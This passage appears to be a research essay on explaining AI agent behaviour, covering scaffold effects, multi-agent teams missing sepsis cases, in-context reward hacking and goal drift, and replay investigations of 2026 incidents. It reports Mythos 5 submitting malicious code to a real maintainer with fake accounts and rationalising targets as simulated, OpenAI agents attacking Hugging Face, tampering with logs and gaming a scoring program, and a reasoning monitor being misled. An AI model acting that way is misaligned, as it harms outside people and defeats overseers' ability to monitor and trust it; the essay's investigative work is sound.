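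Wang and colleagues then built a scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. On web browser tasks, when they switched off the summaries that shorten a long history, the history exceeded the context limit in 67 of 72 runs with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the average score fell from 0.44 to 0.05. Removing the written plan had no clear effect on Qwen's score, but GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.18 to about zero. The median number of turns that GPT-OSS-120B took also fell, from 176.5 to 63, so the plan seems to have kept that agent working.

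In another version, the agent had to search for a tool and then call it through an intermediary function. Qwen found the tools but called them directly by name, so the scaffold rejected the calls. This happened in 95 of 96 runs on one set of tasks. The score stayed the same, but the agent used three times as much text.

A scaffold can also affect a safety test by changing the question. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested a "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends each to a separate call of the model and combines the answers. The parts usually lacked the original question's multiple-choice options. Across six models, this scaffold lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. On a test of whether models resist agreeing with the user's opinions, however, the average effect would be a poor guide to either Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 16.8 points lower, or Llama 4, which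 scored 18.8 points higher.

### A team built from one model

When several copies of a network work together, each has its own context, and the other copies are part of its environment. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found across 12 tasks that such teams could behave less ethically than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

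One of their tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch 27 of them to meet the first goal, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

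The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, running each model about 30 times in each arrangement. In the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer, and the programmers couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, which set avoiding misinformation against attracting views in a news recommender, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. Testing the single agent, or testing the same team on another task, would therefore have been a poor way to predict the team's results.

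Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of the single agent's advantage remained after allowing for these behaviours:

| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's advantage |
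|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours account statistically for 84% of the gap, but the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each program's safety results, which could have influenced its labels. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

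The experiments with different team arrangements are stronger evidence because the researchers controlled the arrangements. In one, the manager made one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety and let that programmer change any file. This raised the sepsis score by an estimated 26 points over the ordinary team, although the effect was uneven with two of the models. Adding a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, gave the most reliable results on both tasks. Group chat and peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In a test on ten consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

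Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard, so a gap means the team chose differently, in this case saving money and missing more patients. All the models were Anthropic's, and for these models the results show that a description of "what this model does about safety problems" has to include the job the model is given in its context.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people but draw on the same resource. In 77 scenarios, they compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator agent that serves everyone.

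In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. A team whose agents could exchange messages achieved 30%, and a team without messages achieved 7%. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to set priorities improved results at every team size.

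A coordinator also has every user's request in one context, so the comparison changes what the network knows as well as how many agents there are. Paliskara and colleagues partly separated these two changes in a fully booked clinic, where agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. In scenarios where the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom the Opus 5 team failed to book in time. Over all the clinic scenarios, new instructions about booking promptly and using information from other callers raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The network was therefore capable of the task, but the earlier instructions had not led it to do what was needed.

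A different problem arose when personal assistants made a group order or booking. One user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In runs that ended with an order or booking, the agent making it had been sent the request 94% to 99% of the time, but had the request in its context when it acted only 47% to 67% of the time. This happened because the agent could act before the scaffold delivered its messages. The order or booking met the request in 56% to 68% of runs when the request was in context and in 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

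Paliskara and colleagues tested this explanation by repeating runs that had failed. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 45.5% of plain reruns and in 47.4% of reruns where only a lead agent could place the order. The figure rose to 73.1% when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. In the runs where the message arrived too late, studying the ordering agent's activations might show why it chose to order, but not why the request was missing.

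### Outputs that return as inputs

A single agent also shapes its own later contexts. Suppose a faulty test requires a function to return 4 when the user's instructions call for 5. The agent adds a special case to pass the test, and its next context contains both the special case and a report that the tests passed. Later edits may build on the mistake.

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing the task as intended. Researchers first studied it mainly in training, where rewards change the weights. According to *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Pan and colleagues showed in 2024 that feedback loops can also cause it during use, while the weights stay fixed. *COBALT* (2026) examined this in coding tasks by giving models incorrect test cases as feedback. The models could change their code but not the tests,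 and even the latest ones often departed from the task to satisfy the feedback. A scaffold that lets the agent decide when it has finished creates a similar risk, according to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), because the agent can pass its own check without completing the work.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) followed agents through ten games of the word puzzle Wordle. The agents kept a memory from game to game and could exploit a hidden solution. Three of the five models did so. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. This fits the idea that the record of the first hack leads to the next, but some runs may also have been more prone to hacking from the start. Deleting the record after the first hack in some runs would help to tell these two explanations apart.

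Agents can also drift from their original goal during long runs. *Technical Report* (2025) measured this "goal drift" over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tested drifted more in long tasks that required them to adapt and pressured them to abandon the goal. The researchers found evidence that the agents became more likely to continue patterns already in the context as it grew.

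More recent agents resist such pressure better, but a bad history can still affect them. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund. Recent models kept to this goal under pressure when they started afresh, but they often drifted from it when given the history of a weaker agent that had already done so. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the history. This could happen in practice whenever one agent takes over another's unfinished work.

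### Sensitivity as a property of the weights

A supporter of internal explanation could reply that the weights determine how the network responds to any context, so an agent's sensitivity to its scaffold is also a fact about its weights.

The reply is right for many of these results. Without a written plan, the same browser scaffold lost most of its value for GPT-OSS-120B but not for Qwen, so the reason must lie partly in how the two networks respond. Training can also make a model sensitive to its scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models trained on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. An investigator might find the source of such a loss in the network, where Gong and colleagues found part of the reason why a scaffold's template made tool calls likely.

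But a sensitivity is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions, not about whether those conditions occurred. Salt is soluble because of its structure, but it doesn't dissolve until someone adds water. Explaining why GPT-OSS-120B stopped early in the browser requires both its dependence on a written plan and the fact that the scaffold had no plan to show it. So even if the reply is right, the scaffold belongs in the explanation. The same reasoning would also make Goose's poor result with Qwen a fact about Goose, because Goose's code determines how it responds to any text a model sends.

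Some effects don't pass through the network's response. When the network produced a response that was too long, OpenCode's code ended the run.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing only how agents were grouped changed the outcome. Each group had nine agents, who shared resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Every agent's prompt included one of 24 numbers. In one condition, all the agents in a group had the same number, and in the other, they had different numbers. Each number went to nine agents in both conditions, so the full set of prompts was identical. With the model Sol, agents sent 160 of 216 requests to resource A in the first condition and 158 in the second. No group completed all eight jobs when its agents shared a number, but nine groups did when the numbers differed. Predicting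 these results would therefore require knowing which agents were grouped together, as well as how the network responds to each prompt.

In principle, someone who fully understood the network could predict its results in a new scaffold from a description of that scaffold. The predictions in these studies came from earlier runs instead. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, Bulut predicted the success rates of held-out runs with an average error of 4.1 points when both the model and the scaffold had appeared in other runs. Averaging the same model's other runs gave an error of 4.9 points. When the scaffold or the model was new, the error of Bulut's method rose to 10.9 points.

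## Explaining an unexpected act after the event

Researchers who compare scaffolds can choose the tasks and collect as many runs as they need, but investigators of an incident start with an unplanned run, in an environment that may have changed since. They can still experiment by replaying the run. To do this, they put the network back into a context from the run, change part of that context and let the agent continue many times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this after one of its own tests went wrong.

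### The attack on a software project

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests AISI was running in July 2026 to measure how well AI models could hack. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

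In the most serious run, Mythos 5 targeted an open-source software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Part of the explanation lies outside the network. Bot Mutiny quotes AISI's admission that, to some degree, "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the exercise with no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Without internet access, the same network could have planned the attack but not carried it out. But these facts don't explain why Mythos 5 chose to attack an outsider when it could have given up.

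AISI and Anthropic published separate reports on that question on the same day in October 2026, after sharing transcripts and discussing their findings. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes its subject as alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it.

### Preserving the run

A replay needs the same version of the weights, the context at each step, the scaffold's code and settings, the results of every tool call, and as much of the environment's state as possible. If the scaffold shortened the history during the run, investigators need the shortened version as well as the full one, because the network received only the shortened one.

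The record of a run can mislead because some AI services show a summary of the model's reasoning, written by another model. In AISI's replays, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts with summarised reasoning contained a refusal to continue, depending on the model under test. The original run also contained one. In AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) attribute these refusals to the summarising model. Someone who saw only the summaries could have concluded that Mythos 5 had refused and then attacked anyway.

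An agent may also interfere with the record, so investigators need a copy that it can't alter. In another incident that July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt writes in a short summary that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to deceive the test's scoring program. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

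A reliable record shows the order of events and what was in the context at each step. It can rule out some explanations, such as one that depends on a file the agent never opened, but it doesn't show which parts of the context affected what the agent did. In August, AISI already had the transcripts but was still unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

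### Replaying from a chosen point

Sampling a single output again requires only the network and its context, but continuing the run also requires something to respond to the agent. AISI couldn't involve the real maintainer again, so it used a language model without internet access to invent the results of tool calls, drawing on the original transcripts where possible. In the earlier notation, the real transition T gives way to a substitute, T̂. For a replay that starts at step k, the probability of the rest of the run is:

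P(steps k to n | Hₖ) = ∏ₜ₌ₖⁿ π_W(aₜ | g(Hₜ)) × T̂(oₜ, eₜ₊₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

The replay uses the same policy π_W as the incident, but every result returned to the agent depends on T̂. The longer the replay runs, the more of its context is invented. A finding about the agent's next output is therefore more reliable than one about what it does 50 turns later.

AISI restarted the run from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. The researchers used the scaffold's usual process to condense the history into a summary, and Mythos 5 continued from there for up to 50 turns. Using a summary made the experiment easier to control, because the researchers could change a fact without finding every mention of it in a long history.

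The original summary called real people "personas" and used the word "sim", as if they were part of a simulation. Before each replay, Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones. This was a sensible way to test whether Mythos 5 would attack without that encouragement, but the replays therefore don't measure how much those words contributed to the original attack. The summary was one way an early mistake could return to the network as an established fact.

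What a replay can explain also depends on where it starts. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in only 21% of the original runs, but it continued the attack in nearly every replay that began just before the code submission. These replays help explain why it continued, but are much less useful for explaining how the run reached that point. An investigator could study that by replaying the run from a series of earlier points. If replays from step 100 led to an attack 20% of the time and replays from step 120 did so 95% of the time, something added to the context between those steps probably made the difference. This could be the agent's own commitment to a plan.

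AISI usually ran each version 25 times. A model with a 10% chance of stopping in each run would still have about a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of continuing in all 25. So 25 out of 25 shows that the model nearly always continues, but it may still sometimes stop.

### Changes that made a difference

AISI wrote 16 clarifications that gave Mythos 5 reasons to stop. Some said that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that real people would suffer the consequences, or that the maintainer was not an authorised target. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers varied the number of clarifications from none to 16 and chose at random which to include.

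None of this reduced the attack rate. With all 16 clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. "Continued" includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting or completing one.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the people were real and out of scope, and told the model to reverse what it had already done to them. Mythos 5 continued attacking in 3 of 25 runs. AISI stresses that it still sometimes attacked, which is a serious failure. The fall from 25 runs to 3 is at least as important for explaining the act. An explicit prohibition stopped most attacks, whereas stating among other clarifications that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets had no visible effect.

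It is less clear which feature of the new section was responsible, because the section gave an order, repeated the relevant facts in a prominent place, and came at the end of the summary. Anthropic had found in September 2026, in a study of a different incident, that position can matter a great deal. In that incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a misconfigured test. When the researchers replayed the run with a reminder to interact only with authorised systems, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time if three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

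Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which an agent tends to continue whatever it has been doing. The same effect could have influenced AISI's replays, since they began in the middle of an attack and the summary described the agent's plan. The summary with the extra section was contradictory, because it listed the next steps of an attack and then forbade the attack.

The September study also measured separately what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings and what it did. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the study added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as without the added evidence. When a tool result explicitly stated that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original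 route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

### Answers and stated reasons

The simplest explanation of the attack on the maintainer is that Mythos 5 mistook a real person for part of the exercise, as it often wrote in its reasoning. To test this explanation, Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted the replays and asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer. After about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue from the same summary without asking, it attacked the maintainer.

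So the attack didn't depend on a context that led Mythos 5 to call the maintainer simulated. This counts strongly against the simple explanation, but it doesn't prove that the network "knew" the truth while attacking. The answer shows what the network produces when someone asks about harm, and the network may not compute anything similar when nobody asks. In AISI's replays, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

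A model's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour. In Anthropic's September study, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note.

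Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files in their projects. Some of its arguments were circular. For example, it argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer couldn't be a stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion.

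AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete the assigned task. The timing fits this explanation, because when the researchers repeated their questions after each turn, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. Another model reviewed the tool results from those 25 runs. It judged that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in one.

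The clarifications test more directly whether the stated reasons caused the attack. If a detail in the summary had been the reason, removing it should have made the attack less likely. Removing several such details did not. Mythos 5 could have replaced them with other reasons, but then no particular reason had much effect on whether it attacked.

Anthropic itself had relied too much on models' stated reasons. In July it reported that its models had attacked real targets in other incidents because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should have avoided strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic also found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the package incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the surroundings were simulated.

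METR's investigators inferred the agents' motives from what they wrote and did. Over several days, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to noze, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt describes days of coordinated work on getting the scoring program to accept cheats, which is stronger evidence of this motive than a remark in one agent's reasoning would be.

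An explanation can fit the record without identifying a cause. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* considers an agent that noted that attacking Hugging Face might be unauthorised and then continued. An observer could say that success mattered more to the agent than the limits on its task. If the agent had stopped, the same observer could have said that it understood and respected those limits. METR concluded that the agents wanted the scoring program. A replay could test this by giving them the program at the start. If METR is right, far fewer should attack. The replay would be difficult to build because each agent's surroundings included hundreds of other agents.

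### Other models in the same position

Giving another model the same summary keeps the scaffold and the starting context fixed, so a difference in behaviour must come from the weights or from chance. In AISI's replays, Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack. The comparison is slightly artificial because the other models took over a history that Mythos 5 produced.

AISI therefore also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given in its written reasoning when it did not.

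| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

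GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but if their reasoning reliably predicts their behaviour, GPT-5.5 is more likely than Opus 5.5 to attack when the obstacles are smaller. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs.

The rates also depend on the scenario. In Anthropic's September study, based on its own simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two organisations counted somewhat different acts, but both found much higher rates for Mythos 5 than for the newer Anthropic models.

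The reason the newer models did better is harder to establish, because they may have recognised the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Anthropic models raised it much more often. A model that holds back because it suspects a test might not hold back in a real incident. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on this point.

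Recognising a simulation can also make a model attack more often. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful if it believed the results were real. AISI still counts its attacks as failures because they broke the rules of the exercise. It also warns against dismissing bad behaviour because a model calls its surroundings simulated, since Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated while attacking a real person.

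### Activations and training

AISI based its findings about Mythos 5 on the model's behaviour, written reasoning and answers. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning and answers come from the model under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify them. The model's activations could provide a partial check on both.

Anthropic tried this in its September study of the package incident. One tool turned activations into paragraphs of text, and another measured how closely an activation resembled those that usually come before a given word. The first can produce false details and the second yields only single words, so Anthropic gave most weight to ideas that appeared in the output of both. The results "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified. Like a successful probe, these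 findings are evidence about what information was present, but not about what caused the attack. A stronger test would be to alter the relevant activations during a replay and check whether the agent stopped.

Even a successful test of that kind would not show how the weights came to produce such behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. AISI suspects that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but describes its evidence as indirect. Anthropic, which has the training records, found examples of biased reasoning in them but no single root cause. The examples did not become more common during training, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding biased reasoning. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning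 in a separate test, so training can at least weaken the tendency, whatever caused it.

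## Judging whether an explanation is good enough

Anthropic could replay its models' misconduct, examine their activations and search its training records, but still found no single root cause. More data of these kinds helps only if investigators can recognise a good explanation. Neuroscientists have argued for years about how to recognise one, because they can now record and alter parts of the brain in great detail without understanding how the brain produces behaviour.

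### Feathers, owls and electric fish

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that experiments on neural circuits can establish causes without providing understanding. Switching off a group of neurons may stop an animal from doing something, but that doesn't show what the neurons contribute. In most cases, the paper argues, researchers should work out what an animal is doing, and by what steps, before looking for the neurons responsible. It cites the vision scientist David Marr, who wrote that nobody could understand how birds fly by studying only feathers. Someone who already knows that birds fly by flapping their wings can ask useful questions about feathers.

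Barn owls can locate a sound in the dark from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that an animal could do this by delaying the signals from its ears by various amounts and detecting which delays make them coincide. Researchers who later looked for such delays in the owl's brain largely confirmed the proposal. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different method and a different circuit, so the owl's neurons would have been a poor guide to the gerbil's.

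Krakauer and colleagues use electric fish to show that even careful work on a circuit can miss something. These fish generate a weak electric field and find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in it. When two fish with the same frequency meet, each changes its frequency to avoid jamming the other. Walter Heiligenberg traced the circuit for this response from the senses to the muscles. For years afterwards, researchers usually studied the fish by distorting the field across the whole body.

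Fish treat distortions across the whole body as signals from other fish, whereas prey distort only a small part of the field. Researchers didn't fully understand this until they tracked hunting fish in three dimensions and calculated the signals reaching the brain. When they applied small, local distortions, they discovered a filtering system in the hindbrain that processes the two kinds of signal differently.

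The prompts in an interpretability study can be unrepresentative in the same way. The tool-call vector, for example, worked far better on selected coding prompts than in long customer-service conversations. In the interview *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2026), Krakauer defines behaviour as goal-directed action that is valid in the animal's own surroundings. An AI agent's natural setting is less clear, because the agent did not evolve in a habitat. The nearest equivalent is probably the range of tasks, tools and scaffolds in which people use it.

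### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated the 3,510-transistor chip from an early Atari games console while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. This gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

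Researchers removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games, but they perform simple operations, such as addition, that any program might use, so it would be misleading to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors also closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it.

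Other methods were more successful. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the activity to six underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods revealed the basic cycle in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

Krakauer and colleagues think the study treated behaviour badly, because it covered ten seconds of activity in which nobody played a game. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would study how objects move on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and then ask how the chip achieves this. Jonas and Kording partly agree, saying that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

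The study shows that researchers can have complete access to a system, and perform causal experiments on it, without finding out how it works. Internal methods may still work on neural networks, because the study tested methods from neuroscience, and removing a transistor is cruder than patching an activation from a carefully matched run.

### Fly brains and the task they perform

Research on fruit flies has since shown how much a wiring diagram can reveal when researchers also know what a circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring diagram gave the number of synapses between neurons, but not how strong each synapse was or how quickly each neuron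 responded. The researchers set these 734 unknown values by training the model to detect motion in videos, without recordings of neural activity.

Researchers trained 50 versions of a model of the fly's visual system and compared the predictions of the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some fly neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, and predicted that the cells feeding into them would not be tuned to motion.

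Good predictions required both detailed wiring and knowledge of the task. When the researchers kept the detailed wiring but set the unknown values at random, the model still predicted the preferences for brighter or dimmer light, but predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. Training the model on the task with only a rough wiring diagram, showing which types of cell connect, also gave poor predictions.

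*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) predicts from the wiring that six other cell types help the fly see shapes. That prediction still needed experimental confirmation.

The fly models support a moderate version of Krakauer and colleagues' argument. The researchers had to know what the circuit does, but they didn't need a detailed study of how flies behave. An AI network's weights are more complete than a wiring diagram because they include the strength of every connection, so nobody has to guess those strengths from the task. Anyone with the weights can compute the activations for any input, but researchers still have to find out what those activations are doing and which inputs matter.

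### Beliefs and working assumptions

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) apply the neuroscientists' argument to language models. They criticise a common way of looking for beliefs, desires and intentions inside a network, in which researchers list the features such a state should have and then look for an internal state that fits. One list for beliefs requires the state to be usually accurate, consistent with other beliefs, present across many topics and used in producing behaviour. Researchers often start by training a probe to tell true sentences from false ones.

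A probe trained to detect whether a sentence is true may instead be detecting whether experts widely believe it, because the two labels would be nearly the same for most sentences. One early truth probe failed on sentences containing a negation, though later probes did better.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that even a good truth probe can't distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, where accepting means treating the claim as true for some practical purpose. Suppose a coding agent acts as though its tests have passed. If it believes they have, it should keep acting that way whatever is at stake, unless it gets new evidence. If it merely accepts that they have, it might rely on the claim when drafting a progress note but run the tests again before releasing the program. A researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what the agent does to tell the difference.

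Intentions raise a similar difficulty. A language model writing a rhyming couplet can have internal states for two possible final words at once, and the word it doesn't choose still affects the line. One philosopher took this as evidence that the model has no intention, since intending one thing should rule out the alternatives. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that keeps a second plan available. It is hard to say which description fits better without seeing how the model behaves when its first choice becomes impossible.

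They propose studying how models behave as four things vary:

- **The model's fixed setup:** its weights and its standing instructions.
- **The prompt:** for example, whether it asks for information, challenges the model or tries to persuade it.
- **The tools:** what the model can do besides write text.
- **The context kept from earlier:** how much of the conversation remains and what it contains.

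The first of these combines new weights, which change the network itself, with new instructions, which change only its context. An investigator would want to separate the two.

One of their examples is a study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models whether single-use plastics should be banned and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After debating the subject or reading about it, the models faced the same question and choice again, and both their answers and their choices shifted. This is useful to know before deploying a model in long conversations. The researchers discovered the shift without looking inside a network, but their study doesn't explain why it occurred.

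Friedman and Duede make a good case against relying on probes alone, but a researcher can vary the stakes and record activations in the same experiment. They mainly criticise current techniques and accept that internal methods may produce important results. Behaviour can be ambiguous too. An agent that reruns its tests before a release may doubt the earlier result, or it may just be following an instruction to test every release. Removing the instruction would help separate these possibilities, as would altering whatever internal state seems to carry the doubt.

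### What access to the network adds

Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can read every activation in a neural network. As Scientific American points out, even recordings from thousands of neurons fall far short of a whole nervous system, so neuroscientists have to generalise from partial observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) add in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that experiments on networks are perfectly repeatable and that researchers can alter any part as precisely as they like. In practice, exact repetition requires the same numerical environment.

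Jonas and Kording had similar access to their chip, so access alone can't answer the neuroscientists' objection. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network that performs well on new data must have learned some of the structure in its training data. They conclude that its internal steps already form an explanation of its outputs, which researchers can try to extract.

One definition of a faithful explanation requires it to match a network's intermediate activations as well as its final output. For each input from some range of data D, the explanation gives a series of intermediate values s₁, s₂, s₃, …, and the network's layers have activations x₁, x₂, x₃, …. The explanation is faithful over D to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ.

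Altering a program's intermediate values can distinguish between methods that give the same ordinary outputs. For example, one program finds the sum of the numbers from 1 to 5 by adding them one at a time, and another calculates 5 × 6 / 2. Both give 15. If someone adds 10 to the first program's running total partway through, it gives 25, but the second program has no running total to change.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give three conditions for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and inserting the information where it doesn't belong must be able to mislead the network. The tool-call vector comes close to meeting all three, but the decoded map in the grid-world study clearly meets only the first.

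How precise an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a network is safe requires more precision than steering it roughly in one direction. The whole approach also depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism. Its weaker form is that people can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour. They present the conjecture as an open problem and don't argue that it is true.

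They define mechanistic interpretability as limited to the network and accept that this leaves something out: "Though models may think, only systems behave." An internal feature might only point to a process elsewhere. For example, an activation might make an agent consult its to-do file without containing any of the items. They expect explanations of single models to be particularly inadequate for groups of agents.

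### What behaviour leaves open

Friedman and Duede's proposal can't fully avoid the limits of watching a system. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove how much an observer can infer about an agent's choices in a new setting. They assume the agent has an internal model of causes and effects and always chooses the action that is best according to this model. They also assume the model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the setting where people have observed the agent.

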